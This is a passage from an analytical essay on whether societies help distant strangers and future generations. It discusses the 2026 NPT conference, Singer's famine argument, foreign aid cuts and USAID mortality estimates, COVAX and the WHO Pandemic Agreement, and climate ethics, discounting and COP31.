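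The NPT is under strain too. Its review conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute, and thinks such disputes should not be their focus. The treaty remains in force without a closing document. The attacks may harm it more than the failed conference did, since governments that see a nuclear power attack a country without nuclear weapons have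 a new reason to want their own.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Woolf had recommended in July that the nuclear powers reissue such statements to strengthen the norm against use. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used the sentence in 1985, before the large reductions in nuclear arsenals. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, so the statement alone is a poor guide to what governments will do. The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

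Trump said that morning that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he added that the Chinese, when asked to stop building, ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own, which he said would be "a hard thing" for him to do. Removing all 2,000 from the usable stockpile would still leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has now.

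## Help for people far away: foreign aid and Covid-19 vaccines

Arms control requires governments to give up weapons that they think protect their own people. Foreign aid requires only money, and not much of it, but most of the benefit goes to strangers. Aid is a poor test of concern for the future, because hunger and disease harm people who are already alive, but it is a much better test of whether people will pay to help those far away.

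### The child in the pond

By November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the whole world had given about £65 million. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer thought this indefensible. As Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, pointed out, Britain had given less than £15 million but had already spent £275 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. His argument is short:

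1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent much of this suffering by giving money.
4. So they ought to give, until giving more would cost them something comparable.

Singer supports the second step with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes hardly matters next to the child's death. Singer adds that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether the passer-by is alone or one of millions who could help. If he is right, giving to famine relief is a duty, and it is wrong to spend the money on fashionable clothes instead.

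Singer believed this version of the principle, but he also offered a weaker one, which requires people to act only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. He thought even this would transform rich societies, given how much people spend on things that don't matter much to them.

### Too much, too far, too many others

The most common objection to Singer's argument is that it demands too much. Taken literally, the stronger principle requires a donor to keep giving until he is nearly as poor as the refugees. Singer accepts this and says that people's failure to live up to a duty is no evidence against it. The philosopher John Arthur objected that people are entitled to give extra weight to their own interests and purposes simply because they are their own. He also noted that someone who sincerely thinks fashion is important could satisfy the weaker principle while giving very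 little. Singer conceded that this made the weaker principle too weak, but he kept the stronger one.

Others have argued that people will stop respecting a moral code altogether if it asks too much of them. Singer answered that what people think they can do depends on what those around them do. Where a rich man who gives away 5% of his income is considered very generous, giving half sounds absurd. The large differences between countries in what they give lend some support to this empirical claim.

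Singer borrowed an explanation from the philosopher J. O. Urmson for why people feel less obliged to help those far away. Societies need strict rules against killing and stealing to survive, but they can survive without helping outsiders. Persson and Savulescu made a similar argument about evolved psychology forty years later, but Singer treated the explanation only as the origin of a habit that people could reason their way out of. The philosopher Frances Kamm has since argued that nearness can itself strengthen a duty to rescue. A simpler worry is that Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond describes a single emergency. Most people would wade in once, but if a child fell in every morning, they might reasonably ask why nobody had built a fence, and they would have to reorganise their lives to keep rescuing children.

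A donor might think he owed only £5, because if about 80 million people had each given that much, they would have covered what the refugees still lacked. Singer replies that this would follow only if the others actually gave. The philosopher Liam Murphy later defended something like the donor's view, holding that people need to do only what their share would be if everyone did theirs. If ten children are drowning and five of the ten adults present walk away, Murphy's view implies that each remaining adult has done enough after saving one child, even though the other five children will drown. It is hard to believe that the rescuers may stop there, though most of the blame surely belongs to those who left.

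Other critics accept the duty to help but doubt that aid works. In the 1970s many people thought that famine relief only postponed starvation, because populations would keep growing. Singer took this seriously enough to suggest, in a postscript, refusing aid to countries that did nothing about population growth. Since then, Bangladesh's fertility rate has fallen from nearly seven births per woman to about two, and the country received aid throughout. The economist Angus Deaton raised a better objection in *The Great Escape* (2013), that governments that depend on foreign money have less need to please their own taxpayers. This counts mainly against large payments to governments. Deaton grants that health aid has saved many lives, and none of these replies is a reason to give almost nothing.

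### Seven tenths of one per cent

In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in official aid by the middle of the decade. Together they have never come close:

| Period | Official aid as a share of donors' national income |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | about 0.5% |
| Average, 1975 to 1996 | 0.33% |
| Late 1990s | about 0.22% |
| 2023 | 0.37% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
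| 2025 | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

Some of this aid is not purely a gift, because it is tied, meaning that the recipient must spend it on the donor's own goods. Kaufmann and Pape left out tied aid and arrived at 0.23% for 1975 to 1996, about an eighth of their estimate of what Britain gave up each year to suppress the slave trade. Norway, the most generous donor, gave 0.81% untied.

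The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count of aid, reports in *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) that its members and associates gave $174.3 billion in 2025. If they had all given the target of 0.7% of national income, the total would have been about $470 billion. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark passed the target. The total includes $23 billion that donors spent on refugees inside their own borders. These donors and the European Union's institutions gave Ukraine $44.9 billion, much of it in loans, which was more than the $28.1 billion they gave all of the world's least developed countries together. Ukraine needed the help, but Europe also had an interest in its survival.

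Foreign aid was 0.34% of donor countries' combined national income in 2024 (OECD 2026). In 2025 the amount of aid fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounts for three-quarters of the drop. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut theirs.

OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall a further 6.9% in 2026, with health aid 29% to 46% below its 2024 level. Malawi pays for about 60% of its health care with outside money, and its health aid from individual donor countries is set to halve. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which were fighting Ebola when the projections came out in June, face cuts of about the same size.

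The OECD attributes the cuts in aid to "policy choices", and poverty at home does not explain them. The donors' economies grew by 1.7% in 2025, and aid had kept rising through the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008. The OECD calculates that aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 if donors gave the same share of their income as in 2025.

Britain's promise on foreign aid proved weak even after it became law. Aid reached 0.7% of national income in 2013, and the target was written into law in 2015, but a minister who misses it only has to explain why to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Britain's aid law left supporters of the target to defend it, whereas Canada's pension rule raises contributions automatically unless ministers act to stop it.

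### What the money did

The strongest case for aid is probably the treatment of HIV. In the early 2000s only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving the drugs that keep the virus in check. In 2003 President George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, an American programme to pay for treatment and prevention abroad. By 2024 it had spent more than $100 billion and, by the usual estimate, saved over 25 million lives, or about $4,000 per life. It also enabled 7.8 million babies to be born free of HIV. Cheap generic drugs made this possible, so cost is part of the explanation, but someone still had to buy the drugs.

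Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, estimated that USAID, the main American aid agency, prevented 91.8 million deaths from 2001 to 2021. They compared 133 countries with themselves over time, adjusting for income, sanitation, medical staff and other influences. Death rates were 15% lower with high USAID funding, of at least $7.10 a person each year, than with little or none, and deaths of children under five were 32% lower. Deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, had no significant link to funding, as expected.

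Aaron Brown, a professor at New York University, told The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million* that the study's figure would credit one agency with more than the entire worldwide fall in mortality. The figure does look too high. The study attributes 25.5 million prevented HIV deaths to USAID, slightly more than the usual estimate for all of PEPFAR, although USAID handled only about 60% of PEPFAR's direct assistance to countries in 2023. The study's funding figures also imply that USAID spent very roughly $7,000 for each death prevented. That would make the agency's whole budget, including its work on schools and governance, more than half as efficient at saving lives as PEPFAR.

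Countries that received a lot of American aid may also have had better governments or more help from other donors, and Cavalcanti and colleagues accept that their method cannot rule out these explanations. But even if their estimate were four times too high, USAID would have prevented about 23 million deaths. James Macinko, who worked on the study, told the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY that the agency had cost the average American taxpayer about 18 cents a day.

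### Forecasting the deaths

Several teams have projected the effects of the cuts. Cavalcanti and colleagues extended their model to 2030. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* describes a later study that covered all donors under a milder and a more severe scenario. According to the October 2026 paper *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, the milder scenario assumed aid would fall by 11% a year.

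| Forecast | What it assumes | Extra deaths by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | USAID loses 83% of its funding in 2025 and all of it from 2026 | 14.1 million (range 8.5 to 19.7 million) |
| All donors, milder version | Aid falls by 11% a year | 9.4 million |
| All donors, severe version | Much deeper cuts | 22.6 million |
| HIV model cited by Cavalcanti and colleagues | Donors cut HIV aid and PEPFAR ends | 0.8 to 2.9 million, from HIV alone |

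The 14 million figure, which newspapers quoted most often, assumes an 83% cut in American aid, but the fall in 2025 was 57%. Asterisk, a magazine that commissioned its own forecasts, notes that the government restored some of the money after an outcry. The model also leaves out emergency measures by governments in the affected countries. The milder forecast for all donors is closer to events. It assumes a rate of cuts that would reduce aid by 21% in the two years to 2026, while the OECD projects a fall of about 28%, with smaller cuts after that. Both large forecasts rely on the same kind of comparison between countries, so if that method exaggerates what aid achieved, it also exaggerates the effect of the cuts. The HIV model tracks infections and treatment more directly, and even its lowest figure is 770,000 deaths.

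### The queue for vaccines

Helping people far away was a harder question with Covid-19 vaccines, because in early 2021 there were not enough for everyone at any price. WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, had set up COVAX in 2020 to buy and distribute doses for the whole world. Each country would get enough for up to 20% of its people, which would cover health workers and most older people, before any country got more. Rich members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer members. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

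COVAX offered rich countries insurance, because in mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. If each candidate had a one in five chance, a country that ordered only one would probably end up with nothing, while a pool that ordered ten would have an 89% chance of at least one success. But rich countries could afford to build a pool of their own. Britain, with 67 million people, ordered some 357 million doses across seven candidates, which on the same odds gave it a 79% chance of at least one success. Once the richest buyers had insured themselves, COVAX was left with the members who had the least money.

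Manufacturers supplied the customers who had signed contracts first. The researchers Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that by mid-November 2020 governments had reserved almost 7.5 billion doses, and that just over half were for rich countries with 14% of the world's people. COVAX was still raising money and had to order later. It also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and when infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022. It eventually supplied nearly two billion, and Gavi estimates that these prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries.

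Two teams have modelled how many deaths wider vaccine sharing would have prevented. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that about 157,000 more people would have survived the first year of vaccination if every country had reached COVAX's 20% target, and about 599,000 if every country had reached WHO's later target of 40%. Sam Moore and colleagues estimated that sharing doses worldwide by age and need, regardless of nationality, would have averted 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or up to 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept their restrictions in place for longer. Both teams had to guess how people would have behaved, but both found that the loss of life was large.

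A government may reasonably put its own citizens first to some extent. A group of philosophers and doctors, including Ezekiel Emanuel and Allen Buchanan, argued in 2021 that it may keep doses until deaths at home have fallen to about the level of a bad flu season, and should then share the rest. Several rich countries went well past that point, vaccinating healthy teenagers while nurses in Africa waited. The original virus was several hundred times as likely to kill an infected 75-year-old as an infected 25-year-old. Vaccinating the young also slowed the spread at home for a while, which narrows the gap between the benefits of vaccinating the young and the old, but not by a factor of hundreds.

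This was not clearly in the rich countries' interest. A study for the International Chamber of Commerce estimated in January 2021 that unequal vaccination could cost the world economy up to $9.2 trillion, with rich countries bearing as much as half of it. COVAX and its sister programmes for tests and treatments were then about $27 billion short. As with smallpox, a rich country might have gained by paying the whole bill, but money could not move a country up the queue for vaccines unless someone ahead gave up a place.

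### A treaty with a missing annex

The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to prevent a repetition. Member states had voted for it the day before by 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

The central promise, in Article 12, is that participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them during a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). A fifth of the roughly 11 billion Covid vaccine doses made in 2021 would have been about 2.2 billion, slightly more than COVAX had hoped for. The timing matters more than the total, because WHO would receive a share of each batch instead of waiting behind earlier buyers.

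However, the article binds only manufacturers that take part, and the rules for governments are much weaker. Each country must "consider" setting aside for others some of what it buys, and "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its needs. These provisions would not stop a rich country from ordering several times what it needs, as many did in 2020.

The agreement also cannot take effect yet, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries where a dangerous germ appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return they would get a share of the products that companies develop from them. WHO's members agreed on a similar exchange for influenza in 2011, four years after Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because it expected that it could not afford the resulting vaccines.

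Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and WHO (2026) announced that they needed up to another year. In September nearly all the regional groups of developing countries called for standard, binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised the approach as "transactional". South Centre, a research body of developing countries, argues in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) that the annex cannot oblige states to hand over pathogens while companies choose whether to give anything back.

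Both sides have a point. Scientists designed the first Covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and any paperwork before a sequence is released could lead to deaths. But a country can't bargain with a sequence it has already published, and after 2021 poor countries had little reason to rely on goodwill. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications, according to MyJoyOnline.

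If the bargain works, it will rely less on generosity than COVAX did, because poor countries will have something that rich ones need, and a company that wants the virus will have to supply doses in return.

### Values, beliefs and rewards

Part of the failure over aid comes from false beliefs. On average, Americans guess that about a quarter of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, but the true figure is around 1%. In a 2010 poll by the Program on International Policy Attitudes, the typical respondent thought 10% would be about right, which would have meant a roughly tenfold increase. People are bad at judging small percentages, so that answer doesn't show that they wanted such an increase. But when the health research group KFF told people the real share in 2025, the proportion who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from well over half to about a third.

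Correct beliefs would not be enough, though, since the remaining third had heard the facts. In Britain, where politicians knew the 0.7% figure and it was widely reported, about two-thirds of the public backed the cut to 0.5% in a November 2020 YouGov poll. Compassion fade may play some part, but it cannot explain why Norwegians, who presumably have the same evolved psychology as everyone else, give four times as large a share of their income as donors do on average. Norway's main parties, unlike those elsewhere, have long agreed that a rich country ought to give, which fits Singer's claim that people take their standards from those around them.

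Governments also get little reward for helping foreigners. The people who gain from aid have no vote in the donor country, and American voters are even less likely to notice a patient treated in Uganda than a levee that has not yet been tested. In the spring of 2021, a minister who sent vaccines abroad would have had to face unvaccinated voters at home. Yet when Philip Clarke and colleagues surveyed people in seven rich countries during the pandemic, around half favoured donating some of their country's doses. This suggests that governments could have shared doses earlier without political ruin, although it is much easier to support donation in a survey than to give up a place in the queue.

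Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never strong enough to make a country accept large sacrifices, and that it works best when combined with a domestic cause. PEPFAR fits this pattern. Evangelical Christians, many of whom distrusted foreign aid, came to see fighting AIDS in Africa as a religious duty, and their support mattered to a Republican president. Senator Jesse Helms, a critic of aid for decades, said in 2002 that he was ashamed of having done so little about the disease. As with abolition, a small, determined group moved a government, at a cost most taxpayers never noticed. In 2025, when another Republican president cut American aid by more than half, protests won back only part of the money.

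## Climate change, 1988 to 2026

Slowing climate change is harder for rich countries than giving foreign aid, which costs them a fraction of one per cent of their income and threatens nobody's industry. It means replacing the fuels that power every modern economy, largely for the sake of foreigners and people not yet born. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a committee of the US Senate that global warming had begun. Later that year two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to report on the science. Burning fossil fuels, the main cause of the warming, then released about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, projects 38.2 billion for this year, an increase of nearly three-quarters over almost four decades in which people have known about the danger.

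### Passing the bill on

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) compares climate change to the story of a fishing boat caught in three storms at once. He describes climate change as a global, an intergenerational and a theoretical storm.

The global storm is the collective action problem among countries. Gardiner adds features missing from the polluted sea example. The economy depends so heavily on fossil fuels that powerful people will resist change, and each country is unsure how badly warming will hurt it. Rich countries produced most of the emissions, and the poor countries that will probably suffer most cannot hold them to account. Gardiner finds this storm, considered alone, almost encouraging, because countries that already trade and negotiate with each other can in principle agree to punish free riders.

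The intergenerational storm is worse. Gardiner cites an estimate that 17% to 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air in a thousand years, and much of the harm from today's emissions will come long after the people who caused it have died. If, to use invented numbers, ending the problem would cost the first generation 1 and the cost doubled each time a generation put it off, the first generation would save 1 by waiting, the second would save 2, and the fifth would face a cost of 16. Each generation wishes earlier ones had paid, but does best for itself by leaving the cost to later ones, who cannot bargain or refuse. A treaty does not help if the governments that sign it represent only people now alive, because they could divide the costs fairly among themselves and still leave most of the damage to later generations.

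This picture is somewhat too bleak, because real generations overlap. A child born this year will be 74 in 2100, and her parents and grandparents can vote. People alive today therefore have a reason to care about damage in this century, but little reason to care about the sea level in 2400.

Gardiner thinks these pressures encourage moral corruption, by which he means accepting bad reasoning because it is convenient. Someone who blames everything on the lack of a treaty can see himself as the victim of a bad system and overlook that he benefits from emissions that harm his descendants. This is a fair warning about much of the economics of climate treaties, which assumes that each government represents its future citizens as well as its present ones. In *Climate Change and Moral Corruption* (2013), Di Paola objects that Gardiner attributes essentially the same motives to everyone, which obscures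 morally important facts. An oil company that funds efforts to cast doubt on the science and a nurse who drives to work both benefit from emissions, but they are not equally to blame.

### The stolen bicycle

Dale Jamieson, a philosopher at New York University, doubts that everyday ideas of right and wrong apply clearly to the nurse. If Jack steals Jill's bicycle, everyone can see who did wrong and to whom. But Jack could instead be one of many strangers who each take a single part, unaware of each other, until nothing is left. Or he could live centuries before Jill and use up the materials that people in her time would need to make bicycles. Jill has no bicycle in any of these cases, but in the last one Jack hardly looks like a thief. Drivers resemble that last Jack because they intend no harm, contribute very little each and will never meet the people they affect. In *Reason in a Dark Time*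 (2014), Jamieson therefore puts less hope in guilt than in new habits of character, such as moderation and respect for nature.

Persson (2017), in *Climate Change*, lists six features that make it obvious that punching someone in the face is wrong: the harm follows at once, the victim is visible, one person causes the harm, one person suffers it, the causal link is plain, and people seldom do it. Driving a car has none of these features. Unlike Jamieson, Persson concludes that none of the six affects how harmful an act is. An obscure causal link can justify doubt about whether there is any harm, but climate science has removed that excuse. On his view, driving feels innocent only because the human mind evolved to notice harms like a punch.

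In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death from heat by 2100 if warming exceeds 4°C. That is about what three and a half average Americans emit in a lifetime. If warming is held to 2.4°C, the toll is roughly half as large. These estimates are uncertain, but even by the lower one, an average American's lifetime emissions would cause about a seventh of a death. Jamieson seems to be right that people do not feel like wrongdoers, but Persson also seems to be right that this feeling is a poor guide to the harm they do.

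A petrol tax works even on drivers who feel no guilt, provided enough voters accept it, so cutting emissions does not necessarily require changing how drivers feel. Kulawska and Hauskeller (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Climate Change*, examined Persson and Savulescu's proposal for moral enhancement as a climate remedy and concluded that theoretical and practical problems probably rule it out.

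### What a future dollar is worth

Gardiner's theoretical storm is the lack of good tools for comparing present costs with distant harms. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which reduces the value of future damage by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a discount rate r, damage D that occurs in t years counts today as D/(1 + r)^t. Over a century, small differences in r matter enormously:

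| Discount rate | Who used roughly this rate | Present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Nicholas Stern, in a 2006 review for the British government | about $250,000 |
| 2% | The typical answer in a 2018 survey of some 200 experts | about $138,000 |
| 4.3% | William Nordhaus, a Nobel prize-winning American economist | about $15,000 |

The discount rate has two parts with very different moral standing. One reflects economic growth. If people in 2126 are much richer, an extra dollar will do less for them, as it does less for a millionaire than for a farm labourer. The other, called pure time preference, gives people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. Stern used 0.1% for pure time preference and 1.3% for growth, while Nordhaus used about 1.5% and about 2.8%.

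Pure time preference expresses the bias towards the near future as an annual discount rate on welfare. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 23% of the same welfare today, and at Stern's 0.1% it counts for 90%. Stern included the 0.1% only because humanity might not survive to suffer the damage, and it implies about a one in ten chance of extinction per century. Ord's estimate of one in six would justify a rate of about 0.18%.

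Nordhaus chose numbers that match the returns people demand on their savings; he did not argue that future people matter less. He argued that if money can earn 4% elsewhere, investing it there would leave later generations richer than a climate policy that returns 1.4%. The argument is sound if somebody makes the investment and leaves it alone for a hundred years. Nobody has set up such a fund, and politicians have raided or scaled back much less ambitious ones, including the reserve that Roosevelt's administration planned for American pensions.

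The choice of discount rate largely determines the policy. Stern valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $85 and wanted deep cuts at once. Nordhaus's estimate at the time was under $10, so he favoured a low tax that would rise gradually. Discounting mattered less for the ozone layer, because the expected benefits of protecting it would have exceeded the costs even at a much higher rate. Stern put the benefits of climate action at only 5 to 20 times its cost, and moving from his rate to Nordhaus's reduces the present value of damage a century away about 17-fold.

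### From Rio to Antalya

In 1992, at a summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted the United Nations climate convention. It committed them to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and asked rich countries to try to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for failing.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries such as China and India. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never joined. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, withdrew in 2011. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with Kyoto targets cut emissions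 at home by about 7%, but that their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods, did not fall. Ostrom had worried that factories would move in this way.

After an attempt to replace Kyoto failed in Copenhagen in 2009, countries stopped trying to negotiate emissions limits and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Its members aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C, but each writes its own pledge, reports on it and submits a new one every five years. Nearly every country joined, partly because the agreement requires so little of them. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) calculated that this last withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

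The thirty-first annual meeting of the convention's members, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, was due to end on 20 November 2026 but ran until 22 November. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that it was the first since 2009 to end without an overall decision. According to the same briefing, Russia and oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and a coalition of more than 130 countries refused to adopt a text without one. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the final draft, and that many developing countries also criticised the lack of progress on funding, including on a proposed $120 billion target for helping them adapt.

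Campaigners in the global South give a different account. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and count more than 100 developing countries that did not support a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels. The convention has fewer than 200 members, so both counts can be right only if some countries wanted the wording but not the roadmap. A negotiator from one developing country pointed out that European governments were making gas deals with African countries at the same time. This charge of hypocrisy has some merit, although Europe's own emissions have been falling for decades.

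The lack of a voting rule helped sustain the deadlock. The convention's members have never agreed on one, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined countries can block the rest. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can tighten existing controls for everyone. Adopting a voting rule for the climate convention would itself require the consent of the countries that benefit from consensus.

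Without a consensus, about 80 countries endorsed a target of raising electricity's share of the energy they use from just over 20% today to 35% by 2035. The target does not require the electricity to be clean.

### The gap

Global greenhouse gas emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. These figures come from the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints in part. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by about 0.8% a year since. The programme thinks it is too early to say that they have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

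The world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C. The most ambitious path still open would let warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100, partly by removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which nobody yet knows how to do on that scale. Countries' pledges fall well short of that path, and also of the easier one that stays below 2°C:

| Cut in global emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
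|---|---|---|
| If countries keep all their current pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) puts warming by 2100 at 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. This is bad, but the projection for current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Anderson's *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* (2025).

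### The forecast of 2012

Savulescu and Persson wrote in 2012 that democracy was likely to fail this test. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes a darker sentence from their book, in which they thought it more likely than not that "democracy will bring history to an end". The emissions of several large countries since that year, rounded from the Global Carbon Project's figures, allow a rough check:

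| Country | Change in fossil carbon dioxide, 2012 to 2024 | Tonnes per person, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about −35% | 4.5 |
| Germany | about −30% | 7 |
| Japan | about −25% | 8 |
| United States | about −7% | 14 |
| Russia | about +5% | 12 |
| China | about +25% | 9 |
| India | about +60% | 2 |

The four rich democracies cut their emissions, and the two authoritarian states increased theirs. This does not show that democracy made the difference. China was industrialising during these years, and India, a democracy, increased its emissions most while still emitting far less per person than the others. Imported goods also account for part of the decline in rich countries, though their emissions still fell by a smaller amount when imports are counted. Still, the table does not support the idea that authoritarian governments would do better, which Mueller (2023) calls "a dangerous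 fantasy".

Britain has cut its emissions by about 3.5% a year. If the whole world cut at that rate from now on, emissions in 2035 would be about 30% lower. That rate is more than enough to stay below 2°C but well short of the 5.7% a year needed for the more ambitious path. So a democracy can cut emissions at a useful speed, though most have not. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions over the past decade while growing richer, up from 22 in the decade before, but together they produce only 26% of the world total.

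The forecast of failure rested on the claim that voters would remove any politician who asked them for sacrifices. International IDEA's *Climate Change and Democracy* traces a similar argument to the political theorists David Held and Angus Fane-Hervey, who blamed short electoral cycles. Some cases fit this argument. Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012 and lost office in 2013, and its successor repealed the law in 2014. In France, a planned rise in fuel tax set off the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, and the government dropped the increase.

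Other votes do not fit this pattern. Canada's Liberals began charging for the carbon in household fuel in 2019 and won the next two elections. In November 2024, 62% of voters in Washington State rejected a proposal to scrap the state's carbon market, which opponents blamed for expensive petrol. They knew about the cost and kept the market, though its revenue also paid for projects in their state.

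Canada eventually abolished its household carbon charge in April 2025, but this case supports the pessimists less clearly. The government returned most of the money, and the country's parliamentary budget officer found that the typical household received more than it paid directly. Surveys showed that many people did not know this. Voters who turn against a policy that leaves them better off are mistaken rather than selfish, and stronger altruism would not correct the mistake.

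Voters may become less willing to support emission cuts as climate damage grows. *Why the impacts of climate change may make us less likely to reduce emissions* finds a large overlap between the effects of warming and the conditions in which authoritarian populism has spread, and warns that voters under stress may choose leaders who oppose cuts. Buchanan and Powell's account, in which moral concern narrows when life seems harsh, suggests the same.

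### Cheap panels and who paid for them

Much of what the successful countries did required little sacrifice. Few households noticed as Britain replaced coal with gas and wind and closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024.

Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 4 cents in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by more than 90% between 2010 and 2025, to $108 per kilowatt-hour on BloombergNEF's figures. The energy researcher Jan Rosenow expects renewables to overtake coal in 2026 as the largest source of electricity (quoted in Paul, 2026, *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*). CSIRO estimates that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles will avoid about half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, offsetting about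 two-thirds of the increase that rising demand would otherwise cause. It expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% this year, partly because of the oil shortage that followed the conflict with Iran.

This pattern favours the cost explanation, and some optimists rely on it entirely. Nordgren (2021), in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, describes the ecomodernists, a group of mostly American writers and scientists who hold that cutting emissions is "fundamentally a technological challenge" and that consuming less would achieve little. According to *Gardiner on climate ethics and moral corruption* (2012), Gardiner answers that a green revolution that benefits everyone would be welcome but is ethically irrelevant, because people would owe their successors action even if it meant giving up things they value. His point about duty is sound, but it isn't evidence against the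 ecomodernists' prediction.

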